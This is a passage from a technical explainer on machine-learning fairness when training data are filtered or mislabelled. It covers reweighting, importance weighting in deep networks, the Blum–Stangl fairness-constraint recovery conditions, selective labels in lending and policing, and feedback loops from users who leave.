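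Group size explains only part of the difference between the 6.1-point increase for the minority and the 2.0-point increase for the majority, because the two cases also had different prevalences. In the first two rows of the table, where the prevalences are the same and only group size differs, the increase was 6.1 points when the group was a fifth of the population and 3.6 when it was half.

A small group suffers more because the overall rate is closer to the larger group's rate. When the minority has a prevalence of 13.5% and everyone else 10%, the overall prevalence is 10.7%. Moving the minority's rate down to 10.7% multiplies its odds by about 0.77, which raises its cut-off from 50% to about 57%. The weights therefore have the same effect on this group as removing 23% of its positives. When the majority has the higher prevalence, its odds fall by only about 7%, and its cut-off rises to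 52%.

The same weights can help if a group's cases are under-recorded. Ionescu and colleagues give the example of postpartum depression, which doctors are less likely to screen for and treat in women from racial and ethnic minorities. Suppose 13.5% of minority women have the condition, but the records include only half of those cases, so their recorded rate is 6.75%. If the majority's rate is 10% and the minority makes up a fifth of the population, the overall recorded rate is 9.35%. The weights would raise the minority's rate to 9.35%, which is closer to the true 13.5% but still too low.

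Kamiran–Calders weights depend only on recorded rates, so they are the same whether a group has few cases or just few recorded cases. Telling these apart requires outside evidence about the true rates. An analyst who has it can weight each group to match its true rate instead of the overall rate. Ionescu and colleagues also suggest setting a separate cut-off for each group when the goal is equal missed-case rates, though they did not test this. That approach also requires accurate labels, because unrecorded cases are left out of the measured missed-case rate.

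The simulations show how the harm arises, but not how large it is in practice. The other three variables were unrelated to group membership, so a model could tell the groups apart only by the group label. Clinical models often leave out race, and the effect would then depend on how well the other features predict race.

Saini and colleagues used a genetic algorithm to search for better weights. It starts with random sets of weights, keeps those that give the best combinations of accuracy and fairness, and repeatedly mixes and alters them. On eleven public data sets, the resulting models often had better trade-offs between accuracy and fairness than models trained with Kamiran–Calders weights or equal weights, especially when the fairness measure was demographic parity. But the algorithm measured accuracy and fairness on the available data, so if people are missing from that data, the search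 can select weights that preserve the effects of dropout.

### Models that fit the training data perfectly

Even correct weights may have no effect on a large neural network. Weights influence a simple model because it has to make some errors, and the weights determine which errors count most. A network with enough parameters may be able to classify every training example correctly, which leaves no errors to weight. It can do this even when outcomes are partly unpredictable, because people rarely have identical features and the network can memorise each person's outcome.

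Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, tested how reweighting affects deep networks by training them to distinguish 5,000 photographs of cats from 5,000 of dogs. They varied the relative weight of the two classes from 256:1 to 1:256. Early in training, the weights strongly affected the share of new images that the networks classified as dogs, but by 1,000 epochs (passes through the training data) the effect had almost disappeared. Networks with different weights agreed on 82% of the test images on average. Networks with the same weights but different random starting points agreed on 78%, so changing the weights altered the classifications no more than changing the starting point did.

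They found the same pattern with BERT, a language model, trained to recognise whether two sentences mean the same thing. Developers usually train BERT on such tasks for three or four epochs, but the effect of the most extreme weights took over 100 epochs to settle. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift*, a small replication from 2025, also found that the effect of weighting on image classifiers faded with training.

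When Byrd and Lipton deleted part of one class from the training data, the networks predicted that class less often, and giving its remaining examples more weight did not restore the balance. This suggests that missing people can distort a network in a way that reweighting cannot repair. Byrd and Lipton propose deleting examples of the other class instead, if the training set is large enough.

*Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) explains mathematically why reweighting can fail. The explanation is easiest to follow for a linear classifier whose training examples can be separated perfectly by a straight boundary. Training usually minimises cross-entropy, a loss that shrinks as the model gives the right answer a higher probability but never reaches zero. As training continues, the boundary approaches the one with the largest margin, which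 is the distance to the nearest examples. Giving an example a weight of 3 is equivalent to including it three times, and *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* (Wang, Chatterji and colleagues, 2021) points out that such copies don't move this largest-margin boundary, although deleting an example can.

### Making weights work in neural networks

One remedy is to keep the network from fitting the training data perfectly, by stopping training early or by adding an L2 penalty, which discourages large parameters. Byrd and Lipton found that an L2 penalty restored some of the weights' influence, but that the neural-network technique called dropout did not. They objected that the effect of the weights then depends on the strength of the penalty, which has no obvious connection to the correction the analyst wants.

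Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) showed in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* how much a well-chosen penalty and stopping time can help. They divided each data set into groups by outcome and one other attribute. In the Waterbirds data, for example, only 56 of 4,795 training images showed waterbirds against a land background. They compared ordinary training with upweighting, which gave every group equal influence, and with group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), which repeatedly increases the influence of groups where the model does badly. The table shows accuracy on the worst-performing group.

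| Data | Ordinary training | Upweighting | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds: type of bird | 63.7% | 88.0% | 91.4% |
| CelebA: hair colour in portraits | 47.8% | 83.3% | 88.9% |
| MultiNLI: logical relation between sentences | 66.4% | 64.8% | 77.7% |

Upweighting helped greatly with the images but made the language model slightly worse, both on average and for the worst group. Sagawa and colleagues think the rarest group received too much emphasis, at the expense of the others. They upweighted by sampling from each group equally often, so these results also apply to resampling.

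These gains required careful tuning. In related experiments with group DRO, the L2 penalties that worked for images were 1,000 to 10,000 times the usual strength, while stronger penalties did not help the language model. The researchers chose the settings by measuring each group's accuracy on separate validation data. An analyst with filtered data can do the same if retention depends only on group and outcome, but otherwise she needs complete validation data.

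Wang and colleagues propose changing the loss function instead. Once an example is on the correct side of the boundary, cross-entropy falls roughly like e^(−z), where z measures the example's distance from the boundary. Suppose one example has a weight of 4, another has a weight of 1, and the model can increase one z only by reducing the other by the same amount. With an exponential loss, the first example's z is higher by ln 4, or about 1.4, which becomes negligible as training pushes both values into the hundreds. With a loss that falls like 1/z, the first example's z is twice the second's, however long training continues.

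They trained image classifiers past the point of perfect training accuracy and found that this kind of loss improved test accuracy by up to 9 percentage points over weighted cross-entropy. Stopping early also helped, and on one of their two data sets it nearly eliminated the difference between the losses. With the new loss, however, an analyst correcting for dropout could no longer use 1/β directly as the weight. In their theory, if one class is ten times as common as the other, the weight that balances the errors is around 10³, not 10, and raising the weights to a power also worked better in their experiments. The analyst would have to find the best power by testing.

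In *Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2026) trained a network on 100 images of each of two handwritten digits and 10 of each of two others. Without weights, the network learned to tell the common digits apart by step 40, common digits from rare ones by step 150, and the rare digits from each other by step 183. With weights, it made balanced progress on all four digits by step 70. In a simplified model of this process, they proved that weights make the network learn these distinctions at nearly the same speed but do not change the final result. The proof uses weights proportional to the square root of the usual ones and covers only performance on the training data.

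Another option is to keep most of a trained network fixed and retrain only its last layer, which has far fewer parameters. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, found that weights still work in this setting but often need to be larger than usual. For a simplified model of the data, they calculated the weight that gives two classes equal error rates as

a + (a − 1) × c / (2π − c),

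where π is the rare class's share of the data, a is the ratio of common to rare examples, and c is the number of features divided by the number of retraining examples. If 20% of the examples are in the rare class, the usual weight is 4. With 200 features and 10,000 examples, the formula gives about 4.2, but with 1,000 examples it gives 7. With 500 or fewer, no weight can equalise the error rates.

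In tests on photographs, the formula predicted the best weight fairly well when data was scarce. Stromberg and colleagues also calculated that weighting produces fewer errors than deleting common examples, especially when data is scarcer. Deletion is therefore a better remedy for fully trained networks than for a retrained last layer. But their formula is meant to equalize error rates, which is a different goal from undoing dropout, so it cannot simply replace 1/β.

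Weights still help in practice, probably because developers often stop training early. In *Not All Pretraining are Created Equal* (2026), removing class weights from a language model that detects polarising text reduced its F1 score, averaged over classes, from 0.80 to 0.72. Another model in that paper dropped from 0.73 to 0.69 when it was trained for three epochs too many. *Rethinking Class Imbalance for Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026) found a smaller benefit on biological data, where class weights raised the average score by 0.026.

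*STaR-DRO* (2026) recommends waiting until at least the second epoch to introduce weights that depend on the model's loss on each group, because early losses are a poor guide to which groups are hardest. Dropout weights do not have this problem, since they are calculated from retention rates.

An analyst can also train without weights and correct the scores afterwards, but a network that fits its training data perfectly tends to give scores close to 0 or 1. If β is 1/3, the correction raises a score of 0.001 only to 0.003, which doesn't change the decision. She should first recalibrate each group's scores on filtered records held out of training, so that about 40% of the people in that data with a score of 0.4 are positive. The correction can then raise 0.4 to 0.67, as it does for a simpler model.

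## Can a fairness constraint repair the model instead?

Reweighting requires a retention rate. Blum and Stangl propose a correction that does not. It selects the classifier with the lowest error on the filtered data among those that satisfy equal opportunity on that data. Dropout can make rejecting all of group B look like the most accurate choice. Such a classifier has a true positive rate of zero in group B, so to satisfy the constraint it would also have to reject every positive member of group A. Because group A's data are complete, all of those extra errors would count toward the classifier's measured error.

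Suppose the 600-person group B from the earlier example is a third of a population of 1,800, and η and β are again 1/3. The other 1,200 people are in group A, where the best classifier also accepts half of the group and misclassifies a third of it.

| Rule | Errors in group A | Errors in filtered group B | Total | True positive rate in A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best classifier for each group | 400 | 133 | 533 | 67% and 67% |
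| Best classifier for A, reject all of B | 400 | 100 | 500 | 67% and 0% |
| Reject everyone | 600 | 100 | 700 | 0% and 0% |
| Accept everyone | 600 | 300 | 900 | 100% and 100% |

Unconstrained ERM selects the second rule, which makes 500 errors. Equal opportunity excludes that rule, and the best classifier makes the fewest errors of the remaining rules.

The best classifier passes the test because random dropout among positives does not change its true positive rate. In the complete data it accepts 200 of group B's 300 positives, and in the filtered data it accepts about 67 of 100. In symbols, the rate after filtering is

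p(1 − η)β / (p(1 − η)β + (1 − p)ηβ),

and β cancels. Sharma and Deshpande (2024), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, show that this is true of every classifier, not just the best one, when retention depends only on group and outcome. The same classifiers therefore satisfy equal opportunity before and after filtering.

### The recovery condition

Consider the people whom the best classifier accepts, and suppose a model rejects them instead. In group A, each rejection adds an error with probability 1 − η and removes one with probability η, a net increase of 1 − 2η. In group B only a fraction β of the positives remain, so the net change is (1 − η)β − η, which is negative when dropout is severe. Weighting the two by the groups' shares of the population gives the condition under which the best classifier beats rejecting everyone:

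(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r((1 − η)β − η) > 0,

where r is group B's share before filtering. With r, η and β all equal to 1/3, the left side is 2/9 − 1/27 = 5/27. The best classifier accepts 900 of the 1,800 people, and 5/27 of 900 is the 167 errors that separate it from rejecting everyone.

Blum and Stangl prove that no other fair classifier needs checking, because error on the filtered data changes linearly as a fair classifier moves from the best one towards rejecting or accepting everyone. The minimum is therefore always at one of the ends. Dropout among positives never makes accepting everyone the better choice, so it is enough to check that the best classifier has lower error on the filtered data than rejecting everyone.

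An analyst can check the condition without knowing β by assuming the worst case, β close to zero, where the condition becomes η < (1 − r)/(2 − r). The limit on η is then 1/3 if group B is half of the population and 3/7 if it is a quarter. She can estimate η from the error rate in group A and take r from a census.

When the condition fails, the constraint makes the classifier worse. With η and β at 1/3, the condition fails once group B exceeds three-quarters of the population. The fair classifier with the fewest errors then rejects everyone in both groups, whereas ERM without the constraint would have classified group A correctly.

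### Which methods work for which kind of bias

Blum and Stangl compared equal opportunity with two other constraints and with reweighting that matches group B's base rate to group A's. "No" means the method can fail even with unlimited data.

| Method | Positives missing | Positives mislabelled | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal opportunity | Yes, under the condition above | Yes, if (1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r((1 − η)(1 − 2ν) − η) > 0 | Yes, under two similar conditions |
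| Equalized odds | Yes, under the same condition | No | No |
| Demographic parity | No | No | No |
| Reweighting | Yes | Yes | No |

The two conditions in the last column also allow for missing negatives:

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r((1 − η)βPOS(1 − 2ν) − ηβNEG) > 0

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r((1 − η)βNEG − ηβPOS(1 − 2ν)) > 0.

The first condition ensures that the best classifier beats rejecting everyone, and the second ensures that it beats accepting everyone. Both hold for any combination of the three rates if η is below 1/4 and group B is at most a third of the population. They also hold in the 800-person example, where missing negatives and wrong labels cancelled out and left reweighting with a tie. In that example, rejecting all of group B does not increase the error on the recorded data, but also rejecting group A's positives does.

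Equalized odds fails under mislabelling because it compares false positive rates as well as true positive rates. Suppose the features predict the outcome perfectly and half of group B's 300 positives are labelled negative. The best classifier accepts those 150 people, who are wrongly counted as false positives. It has no false positives in group A, so the constraint rules it out.

Demographic parity fails even under simple dropout. Suppose p = 1/2, η = 0 and β = 1/2, and group B starts with 600 people. After dropout, 150 positives and 300 negatives remain. The best classifier accepts a third of these 450 people but half of group A. If group A is the larger group in the data, the way to equalise the acceptance rates with the fewest errors is to accept 75 of group B's negatives.

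Sharma and Deshpande state conditions under which demographic parity recovers the best classifier, but those conditions also hold for filters like this one, where demographic parity cannot recover it. Their formula fits a calculation in which the filter changes the balance of outcomes among people with the same features but not how common those features are. An analyst could create that situation by first weighting the filtered data to match the features of a complete sample, even one without outcomes. In the 1,800-person example, the best classifier would then make 623 weighted errors, compared with 763 for rejecting everyone. Feature weights alone would still leave group B rejected, but adding the constraint would correct this, provided that the best classifier accepts the same share of each group.

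The right method depends on the type of bias, and Favier and colleagues show that the data can sometimes rule out mislabelling. In one of their toy data sets, no man with only a bachelor's degree succeeds and every man with a doctorate does. Random mislabelling would have produced exceptions to at least one of these patterns, so the men's labels must be right and their true base rate must be 71%. Among women, those with doctorates succeed most often, two-thirds of the time, so at most a third of women's positive labels can have been lost. The women's true base rate is therefore at most 41%. If the true base rates are equal, mislabelling alone cannot explain the gap, though dropout always could.

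### People with intermediate chances

In the theorem, everyone's chance of being positive is either η or 1 − η. Sharma and Deshpande give a different proof that shows why this matters. An equal opportunity constraint moves each group's cut-off. The model recovers the best classifier as long as both cut-offs fall between η and 1 − η, because nobody's chance lies in that range and so nobody is misclassified.

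Real populations have people in that gap. Suppose instead that chances vary continuously and are distributed in the same way in both groups. Equal true positive rates then require the same true cut-off in both groups, and the one with the lowest error on the filtered data is

1 / (2 − r(1 − β)).

A model that ignored group membership would use this cut-off, because a share r(1 − β) of all positives is missing. The results below are for r = β = 1/3.

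| Training | Cut-off for group A | Cut-off for group B |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 50% | 75% |
| Equal opportunity | 56% | 56% |
| Correct weights | 50% | 50% |

The constraint spreads the effect of dropout over both groups instead of removing it. Group B gains much more than group A loses. If B is a tenth of the population, the common cut-off falls to 52%. But an analyst who knows the retention rate will do better with weights.

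### Unequal groups

The constraint excludes the best classifier unless that classifier satisfies equal opportunity in the full population. Blum and Stangl guarantee this by assuming that both groups have the same p, the share of people the best classifier accepts, and the same η, the probability that a person's label differs from its prediction. If η is 1/3 and the best classifier accepts half of group A but a fifth of group B, its true positive rates are 67% for A and 33% for B. The constraint would then force the use of a less accurate classifier even if nobody were missing from the data.

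*Practical Estimation of the Bayes Optimal Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff with Soft Labels* (2026) notes that the most accurate classifier for a population may violate a fairness constraint, so an analyst cannot assume that true positive rates will be equal across groups.

*A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* tested the assumption on synthetic data. It shifted group A's features so that the share of people the best classifier accepts differed between groups A and B by up to 50 percentage points. The filter removed 40% of group B's positives, and the models had 30,000 training examples. Equalized odds recovered the best classifier when the shares were equal. As the gap between the shares grew, the model's decisions differed more from the best classifier's.

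### How much data the constraint needs

The theorem also assumes unlimited data. In a second experiment with the sandbox tool, the researchers met all the theorem's other conditions: group B made up 20% of the population, η was 0.4, and both groups had nearly equal base rates. They removed up to 90% of group B's positives, trained seven-parameter logistic regressions under an equalized odds constraint, and repeated each test 50 times. The table shows how often the constrained model agreed with the best classifier on unfiltered test data, averaged over all levels of dropout.

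| Training examples | Agreement with the best classifier |
|---|---|
| 300 | 83.7% |
| 3,000 | 94.2% |
| 30,000 | 98.2% |

When there were 300 examples and 90% of group B's positives were removed, agreement within group B was only about 64%. Group B would have had about 30 positives before filtering and three afterwards, far too few to estimate a true positive rate.

With 3,000 examples, the unconstrained model did better than the constrained one when no more than 20% of the positives were missing. The theory explains this. When η is 0.4, ERM collapses only if β is below 2/3, so at low levels of dropout there was no collapse to repair and the constraint only added noise. With 30,000 examples, the constrained model was better at almost every level. (The paper omits the "− η" from Blum and Stangl's condition, which would make it true for any values, but these settings satisfy the correct version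 too.)

### Extending the theorem

Sharma and Deshpande relax several of the original assumptions. They prove that the two conditions for combined bias are necessary as well as sufficient, which Blum and Stangl had already noted when they called their theorem tight. They also let η vary from person to person, up to a limit below 1/2, and use that limit in place of η in the conditions.

The theorem for this second extension needs only one more assumption to be correct, that the best classifier has equal true positive rates in both groups (equal opportunity). Sharma and Deshpande state that this holds if the classifier accepts the same share of each group and the base rates are equal, but it does not follow. Suppose half of each group is positive and the best classifier accepts half of each. If it is always right in group A but wrong about 20% of those it accepts and 20% of those it rejects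 in group B, its true positive rates are 100% in A and 80% in B.

Another version of the theorem applies to any population by letting the classifier abstain from difficult cases, perhaps so that a person can decide them. If the penalty for abstaining is a third of the penalty for an error, the best such classifier abstains whenever someone's chance of being positive is between 1/3 and 2/3. Under the same two conditions, the constrained model makes the same predictions as this classifier for everyone else. Abstaining recreates the gap that the original theorem requires, but it leaves people in the gap without a prediction they can rely on.

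The most general version allows any population and any set of classifiers, provided that the best classifier is "robust", meaning that it stays the best when everyone's chances change slightly. Sharma and Deshpande say that this version covers extreme under-representation, but it allows heavy dropout only when positives and negatives drop out at almost the same rate, which is the least harmful kind. If the permitted change is ε, the retention rate for positives must be within a factor of 1 ± ε of the rate for negatives, and the paper's illustration uses ε = 0.05. The example with β = 1/3 would require an ε of at least 2/3.

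All of these versions still require the best classifier to be fair already, dropout to be independent of features among people in the same group with the same outcome, and data to be unlimited.

### Comparing fair classifiers on biased data

*On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias* tested how well nine fairness methods withstand this kind of bias, using the Adult, Bank Marketing, COMPAS and German Credit datasets and a synthetic one. The researchers kept between 10% and 100% of the disadvantaged group's positives and, independently, between 10% and 100% of its negatives, which gave 100 combinations. In ten other settings, they relabeled up to 90% of the group's positives as negative. They left the test data unchanged and ran each experiment five times. The table describes six of the methods.

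| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kamiran–Calders weights | Makes group and recorded outcome independent | Stable |
| Adaptive reweighing | Adjusts weights until the trained model meets the constraint | Stable, with low unfairness |
| Exponentiated gradient | Repeatedly reweights and retrains, then chooses at random among the resulting models | Stable, with low unfairness |
| Grid search | Tries a range of weights and keeps one model | Very unstable |
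| Prejudice remover | Penalises predictions that depend on group | Very unstable; some COMPAS results were off the charts' scale |
| Equalized odds post-processing | Adjusts decisions by group after training | Stable unfairness, except on German Credit |

The three stable methods often ranked among the three whose results varied least across the 100 combinations. Ordinary logistic regression, with no fairness method, was also reasonably stable and was often fairer than many of the methods designed for fairness.

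Stability is a limited measure of success, since a model that rejected everyone would be perfectly stable. In 45 of the 100 combinations, the group lost a larger share of its negatives than of its positives, so an average over all 100 mixes opposite distortions. *BiMi Sheets* (2025) also cites research that found three of the five data sets, Adult, COMPAS and German Credit, unsuitable for benchmarking such methods.

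The paper offers a theorem to explain why Kamiran–Calders weights are stable, but the bound is too loose to explain it. Under the theorem, the weighted loss on the filtered data lies between α²/4 and 4/α times the true loss, where α is the size of the smallest combination of group and outcome divided by that of the largest. Even if all four combinations are the same size, so that α is 1, a model with a true error of 10% could have a weighted error anywhere from 2.5% to 40%.

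The success of adaptive reweighing is more informative, because the method was designed to correct wrong labels. *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (Jiang and Nachum, 2019) assumes that an unbiased labelling rule exists and derives weights that recover it from biased labels. Dropout among positives also lowers a group's apparent rate of positive outcomes, so a method that raises this rate until a fairness constraint holds can help with either problem.

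Recent results are less encouraging. *Fair Bayesian Data Selection via Generalized Discrepancy Measures* (2025) compared methods on photographs of faces with biased labels. At the higher of two levels of bias, ordinary ERM had an accuracy of 77.0% and a demographic parity gap of 0.252. FERM, which adds a fairness constraint to ERM, had 78.0% and 0.225, and FairBatch, which changes how often the model trains on each group, had 72.1% and 0.254. *Projected Boosting with Fairness Constraints* (2026) cautions that making the weighted training data fair does not guarantee that the final classifier will be fair.

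### Selection bias and missing values

Wang and Singh (2021), in *Analyzing the impact of missing values and selection bias on fairness*, show that accuracy is a poor indicator of such problems. They trained logistic regressions on three synthetic data sets of 5,000 people. The first was balanced, with about 51% positives among both women and men. The most biased had 36% positives among women and 66% among men.

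| | Balanced | Some bias | More bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 76.8% | 77.0% | 77.1% |
| Lower acceptance rate divided by the higher | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Positive women rejected | 37% | 42% | 47% |
| Positive men rejected | 26% | 24% | 20% |

Accuracy hardly changed, while the ratio of acceptance rates fell far below 0.8, a common threshold for discrimination. However, the test sets had the same range of bias as the training sets, so the steady accuracy does not show that the models would do equally well on a complete population.

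Wang and Singh delete or duplicate records until group and outcome are independent. When bias exceeded 20% on their scale, this improved fairness by over 40% and changed accuracy by less than 2%. But any difference in base rates counts as bias on that scale, so the method, like Kamiran–Calders weights, would also remove a real difference. Wang and Singh acknowledge that it cannot fix a bias that can be detected only with outside knowledge.

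They also blanked out about 20% of the values in one feature. Accuracy stayed near 76% for all three patterns of missing values, but the ratio of acceptance rates fell from 0.90 to 0.89 when the blanks were completely random, to 0.75 when they depended on observed data, and to 0.66 when they depended on the missing value itself. But Bhatti and colleagues found no significant effect of the pattern on fairness, so the result may depend on the data and on how the model handles blanks.

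Wang and Singh correct for blanks by giving incomplete records less weight and complete ones more. This improved fairness by 5% to 20% when the blanks depended on observed data and affected more than 5–10% of records. Some of that gain may not come from correcting for blanks. In their worked example, the weights also raise the odds of a positive outcome in the disadvantaged group from 0.60 to 0.68 and slightly lower them in the other group, which would bring acceptance rates closer together even if the blanks did no harm.

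### What an analyst needs to know

A fairness constraint requires less knowledge than reweighting when the analyst has complete data for a large group A but cannot tell how many of group B's positives are missing or mislabelled. She can apply it without a retention rate or a complete sample of group B, but she needs good reason to believe that the best classifier would have equal true positive rates for both groups, and enough remaining positives in group B to measure its rate.

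If only positives are missing and the base rates are equal, she can work out β from group A's base rate and use weights, which put the cut-offs in the right place even for people with intermediate chances. If the groups differ in base rates or in how well the features predict outcomes, then to use the constraint she would have to know the true gap between the best classifier's true positive rates in the two groups and require the model to reproduce it. To use weights, she would need to know only the retention rates.

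Both methods need further information if retention depends on features. In the earlier example, half of would-be graduates have high grades, and they stay at a rate of 1/2 while the others stay at 1/6. A classifier that accepts only people with high grades has a true positive rate of 50%, but the rate appears to be 75% on the filtered data. A constraint would therefore match the incorrect 75% to group A's rate. *Robust Fairness-aware Learning Under Sample Selection Bias* applies inverse-retention weights to both the fairness constraint and the error. Its proof covers dropout that depends on features and group but not directly on the outcome. If the rates for each outcome were known, the same weights would correct both the constraint and the error in this example, but the constraint was meant to avoid the need for retention rates.

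## What happens when decisions determine who stays in the data?

A lender learns whether people repay only if it lends to them, and police learn whether someone is carrying a weapon only if they search that person. Similarly, *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that a judge who detains a defendant never learns whether he would have come to his trial. Researchers call such outcomes selective labels because an earlier decision selected the people whose outcomes are known. *Hidden Tails* (2026) counts 390,644 applications in the 2012 records of LendingClub, an online lender. The company rejected 337,277 of them, so 86% have no repayment outcome.

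A model trained on past borrowers helps decide who will be in the next training set. In a toy example from *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026), each model accepts only people with one particular feature value, all of whom turn out to be positive. The new data therefore contain no negative cases, so each retraining pushes the model towards more confidence, and its single parameter goes to its upper limit.

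### Equal rates in the records, unequal rates among applicants

A fairness constraint can make this worse. Suppose groups A and B each include 100 applicants who would repay, 60 with strong credit records and 40 with weak ones. A bank previously lent to all of them except 30 of the people in group B with weak records. A rule that accepts only strong records has a true positive rate of 60% in both groups, but in the bank's data the rate appears to be 60% for group A and 86% (60 out of 70) for group B.

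To equalise these rates, the bank could also accept 26 of the people in group A with weak records. Both rates would then be 86% in the data, but the true rates would be 86% for group A and 60% for group B. The constraint would turn an even-handed rule into one that favours group A, as the bank's earlier decisions did.

Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, call the remaining gap residual unfairness. In their model, Z = 1 if an earlier decision put a person in the training data, and T = 1 if the person belongs to the target population. The developer gives each group its own cut-off so that true positive rates match where Z = 1. Let Δ be a group's true positive rate in the target population minus its rate in the training data. The gap in the target population is then

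Δ for group A − Δ for group B.

In the example, Δ is 0 for group A and −26 percentage points for group B, so the gap is 26 points.

Kallus and Zhou prove that if the old filter made A's positive members look weaker than they are and B's look stronger, the constraint cannot favour group B and harms it at some cut-offs. This pattern is unusual because a sensible lender picks the stronger applicants from both groups. For the usual case, they prove that if the filter inflated B's apparent true positive rate more than A's throughout a range of cut-offs, every constrained classifier with cut-offs in that range is unfair to B. In a simulation with 100,000 loan applicants, this happened whenever the constraint set the apparent true positive rate between 58% and 95%.

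The problem disappears if inclusion depends only on group, but if it depends on features, the choice of feature can determine who is harmed. Kallus and Zhou removed the tenth of credit card holders with the lowest incomes from one data set and found that the constraint would disadvantage people under the median age of about 32. When they instead removed the tenth with the lowest income per dependent, the constraint would disadvantage the older group.

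An analyst with benchmark data can estimate the true rates by weighting each person by P(T = 1) / P(Z = 1), given their features and group. In the bank's data, each of the 10 remaining people in group B with weak records counts four times. The rule that accepts only strong records then has the correct rate of 60 / (60 + 40), or 60%. A bank can calculate these weights if it kept its rejected applications, but other analysts need an outside source such as a census. Like the census weights for UK Biobank, these weights fail if absence also depends on the outcome.

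Even a lender that kept its rejected applications may find them hard to compare with its loans. According to *Hidden Tails*, LendingClub's files list the amount requested for rejected applications, but for loans they list an amount the company may have reduced. A model trained to tell the two files apart could learn differences in record-keeping instead of differences between applicants.

### Stop, Question and Frisk

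Kallus and Zhou tested their method on New York's Stop, Question and Frisk programme, which let police stop people in public on reasonable suspicion. Officers stopped around 600,000 people in 2011, and about 90% of the stops produced no evidence of a crime. Kallus and Zhou trained a logistic regression on stops for suspected weapon possession to predict the probability that a search would find no weapon. They then adjusted the cut-offs to satisfy equal opportunity or equalized odds in the stop records.

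To estimate error rates for the whole city, they weighted the stops to match the racial make-up of each police precinct in census survey data, and capped the weights at 10. The table shows the share of innocent people the model would target.

| | Equal opportunity: stop records | Equal opportunity: city | Equalized odds: stop records | Equalized odds: city |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 11% | 14% | 14% | 17% |
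| Black Hispanic | 11% | 15% | 14% | 19% |
| White Hispanic | 11% | 20% | 14% | 22% |
| Other | 11% | 16% | 14% | 17% |
| White | 11% | 11% | 14% | 15% |

Under equalized odds, the model also missed 20% of weapon carriers in every group in the records. Citywide, it missed an estimated 22% of white weapon carriers and 12% of white Hispanic weapon carriers.

The city estimates depend on the strong assumption that, within each precinct and racial group, the people officers stopped resemble everyone else in their other features. Those features include 30 recorded reasons for suspicion, and officers would have had no reason to suspect most passers-by. The study is therefore better evidence that a fairness constraint can fail for people outside the records than of how many innocent New Yorkers a real system would target.

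Goel and colleagues found similar failures on other data. They deleted people with low predicted chances of a favourable outcome from the training sets but kept the test sets complete. On COMPAS, a method that equalises false negative rates left a gap in those rates of 0.6 percentage points in the filtered training data and 9.9 points in the test data. On Adult, Kamiran–Calders weights left a gap in acceptance rates of 24 points after the deletions, compared with 7 points with the full training set.

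### When a biased decision helps the group it was biased against

Kallus and Zhou assume in their weighting that the earlier decisions depended only on recorded information. Rambachan and Roth (2019) show in *Bias In, Bias Out?* that the bias can reverse if the decision-maker also used unrecorded information.

Suppose 100 applicants from each of two groups have the same résumé. Half of each group impress at interview, and 80% of those people would succeed in the job, compared with 40% of the others. A prejudiced manager hires everyone from group A but only the impressive half of group B. Among the people hired, 60% from A and 80% from B succeed. A model trained on these outcomes using only résumé and group will predict more success for applicants from B, although the two groups of applicants are equally likely to succeed.

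Rambachan and Roth prove that, under these conditions, more prejudice against a group makes the model more favourable to it. This result depends on the label, though. If the developer trains the model to predict whom the manager would hire, the model reproduces his prejudice, since he hired 100% of A and 50% of B. The same happens if the developer counts everyone the manager rejected as a failure, because the success rates become 60% for A and 40% for B.

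They checked this using New York police searches, treating the officer's stated reason for the stop as unrecorded. They simulated increasing bias by keeping more searches of African Americans and fewer of white people. As the bias grew, fewer African Americans fell in the half of people the model considered most likely to carry contraband. When the model instead predicted whether police would search someone, more African Americans fell in the top half as the bias grew.

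The result compares more prejudice with less, so it does not show that any of these models is fair. The favourable scores for group B are also too high. A firm that hired everyone from group B would expect 80% to succeed but find that only 60% did, and a model retrained on those records would lose its preference for B. When decision-makers used unrecorded information, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) gives only a range of possible values for an algorithm's accuracy and fairness, and only for certain measures of error.

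### Users who leave

People can also remove themselves from the data. Someone whose accent a speech recogniser keeps misunderstanding may stop using it, and the developer then has fewer recordings of that accent for the next version. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, model this in rounds. For each group,

users in the next round = current users × ν(loss) + new users,

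where ν is the share of users who stay, which falls as the group's average loss rises. After each round, the developer retrains the model on the current users.

For example, suppose a service has one adjustable setting. Group A is best served at 0 and group B at 1, and each user's loss is the squared distance between the setting and their group's ideal. The setting that minimizes average loss then equals B's share of the users. Suppose also that in each round, the fraction of each group that leaves equals that group's loss, and 100 new users join each group.

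| Round | Users in A | Users in B | Setting | Loss for A | Loss for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 400 | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| 2 | 604 | 356 | 0.37 | 0.14 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 621 | 315 | 0.34 | 0.11 | 0.44 |
| 4 | 651 | 276 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.49 |

In round 1, 36% of group B leaves, 256 users remain, and 100 new ones join. B's share falls from 40% to 37%, so the retrained service suits B less well, and a larger fraction leaves in round 2. If this continues, the setting approaches 0 and almost every new user from group B leaves after one round.

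Starting with equal groups may not prevent this. With 400 users each, the setting would be 0.5 and both groups would stay at 400, but any small imbalance would grow by about a quarter each round. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that equality is unstable if improving the model for one group harms the other enough and users are sensitive enough to errors. In their simulation, two equal groups began with similar accuracy, but in most runs ERM's accuracy for the group that became the minority fell rapidly after about 300 rounds.

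### Training for the worst case

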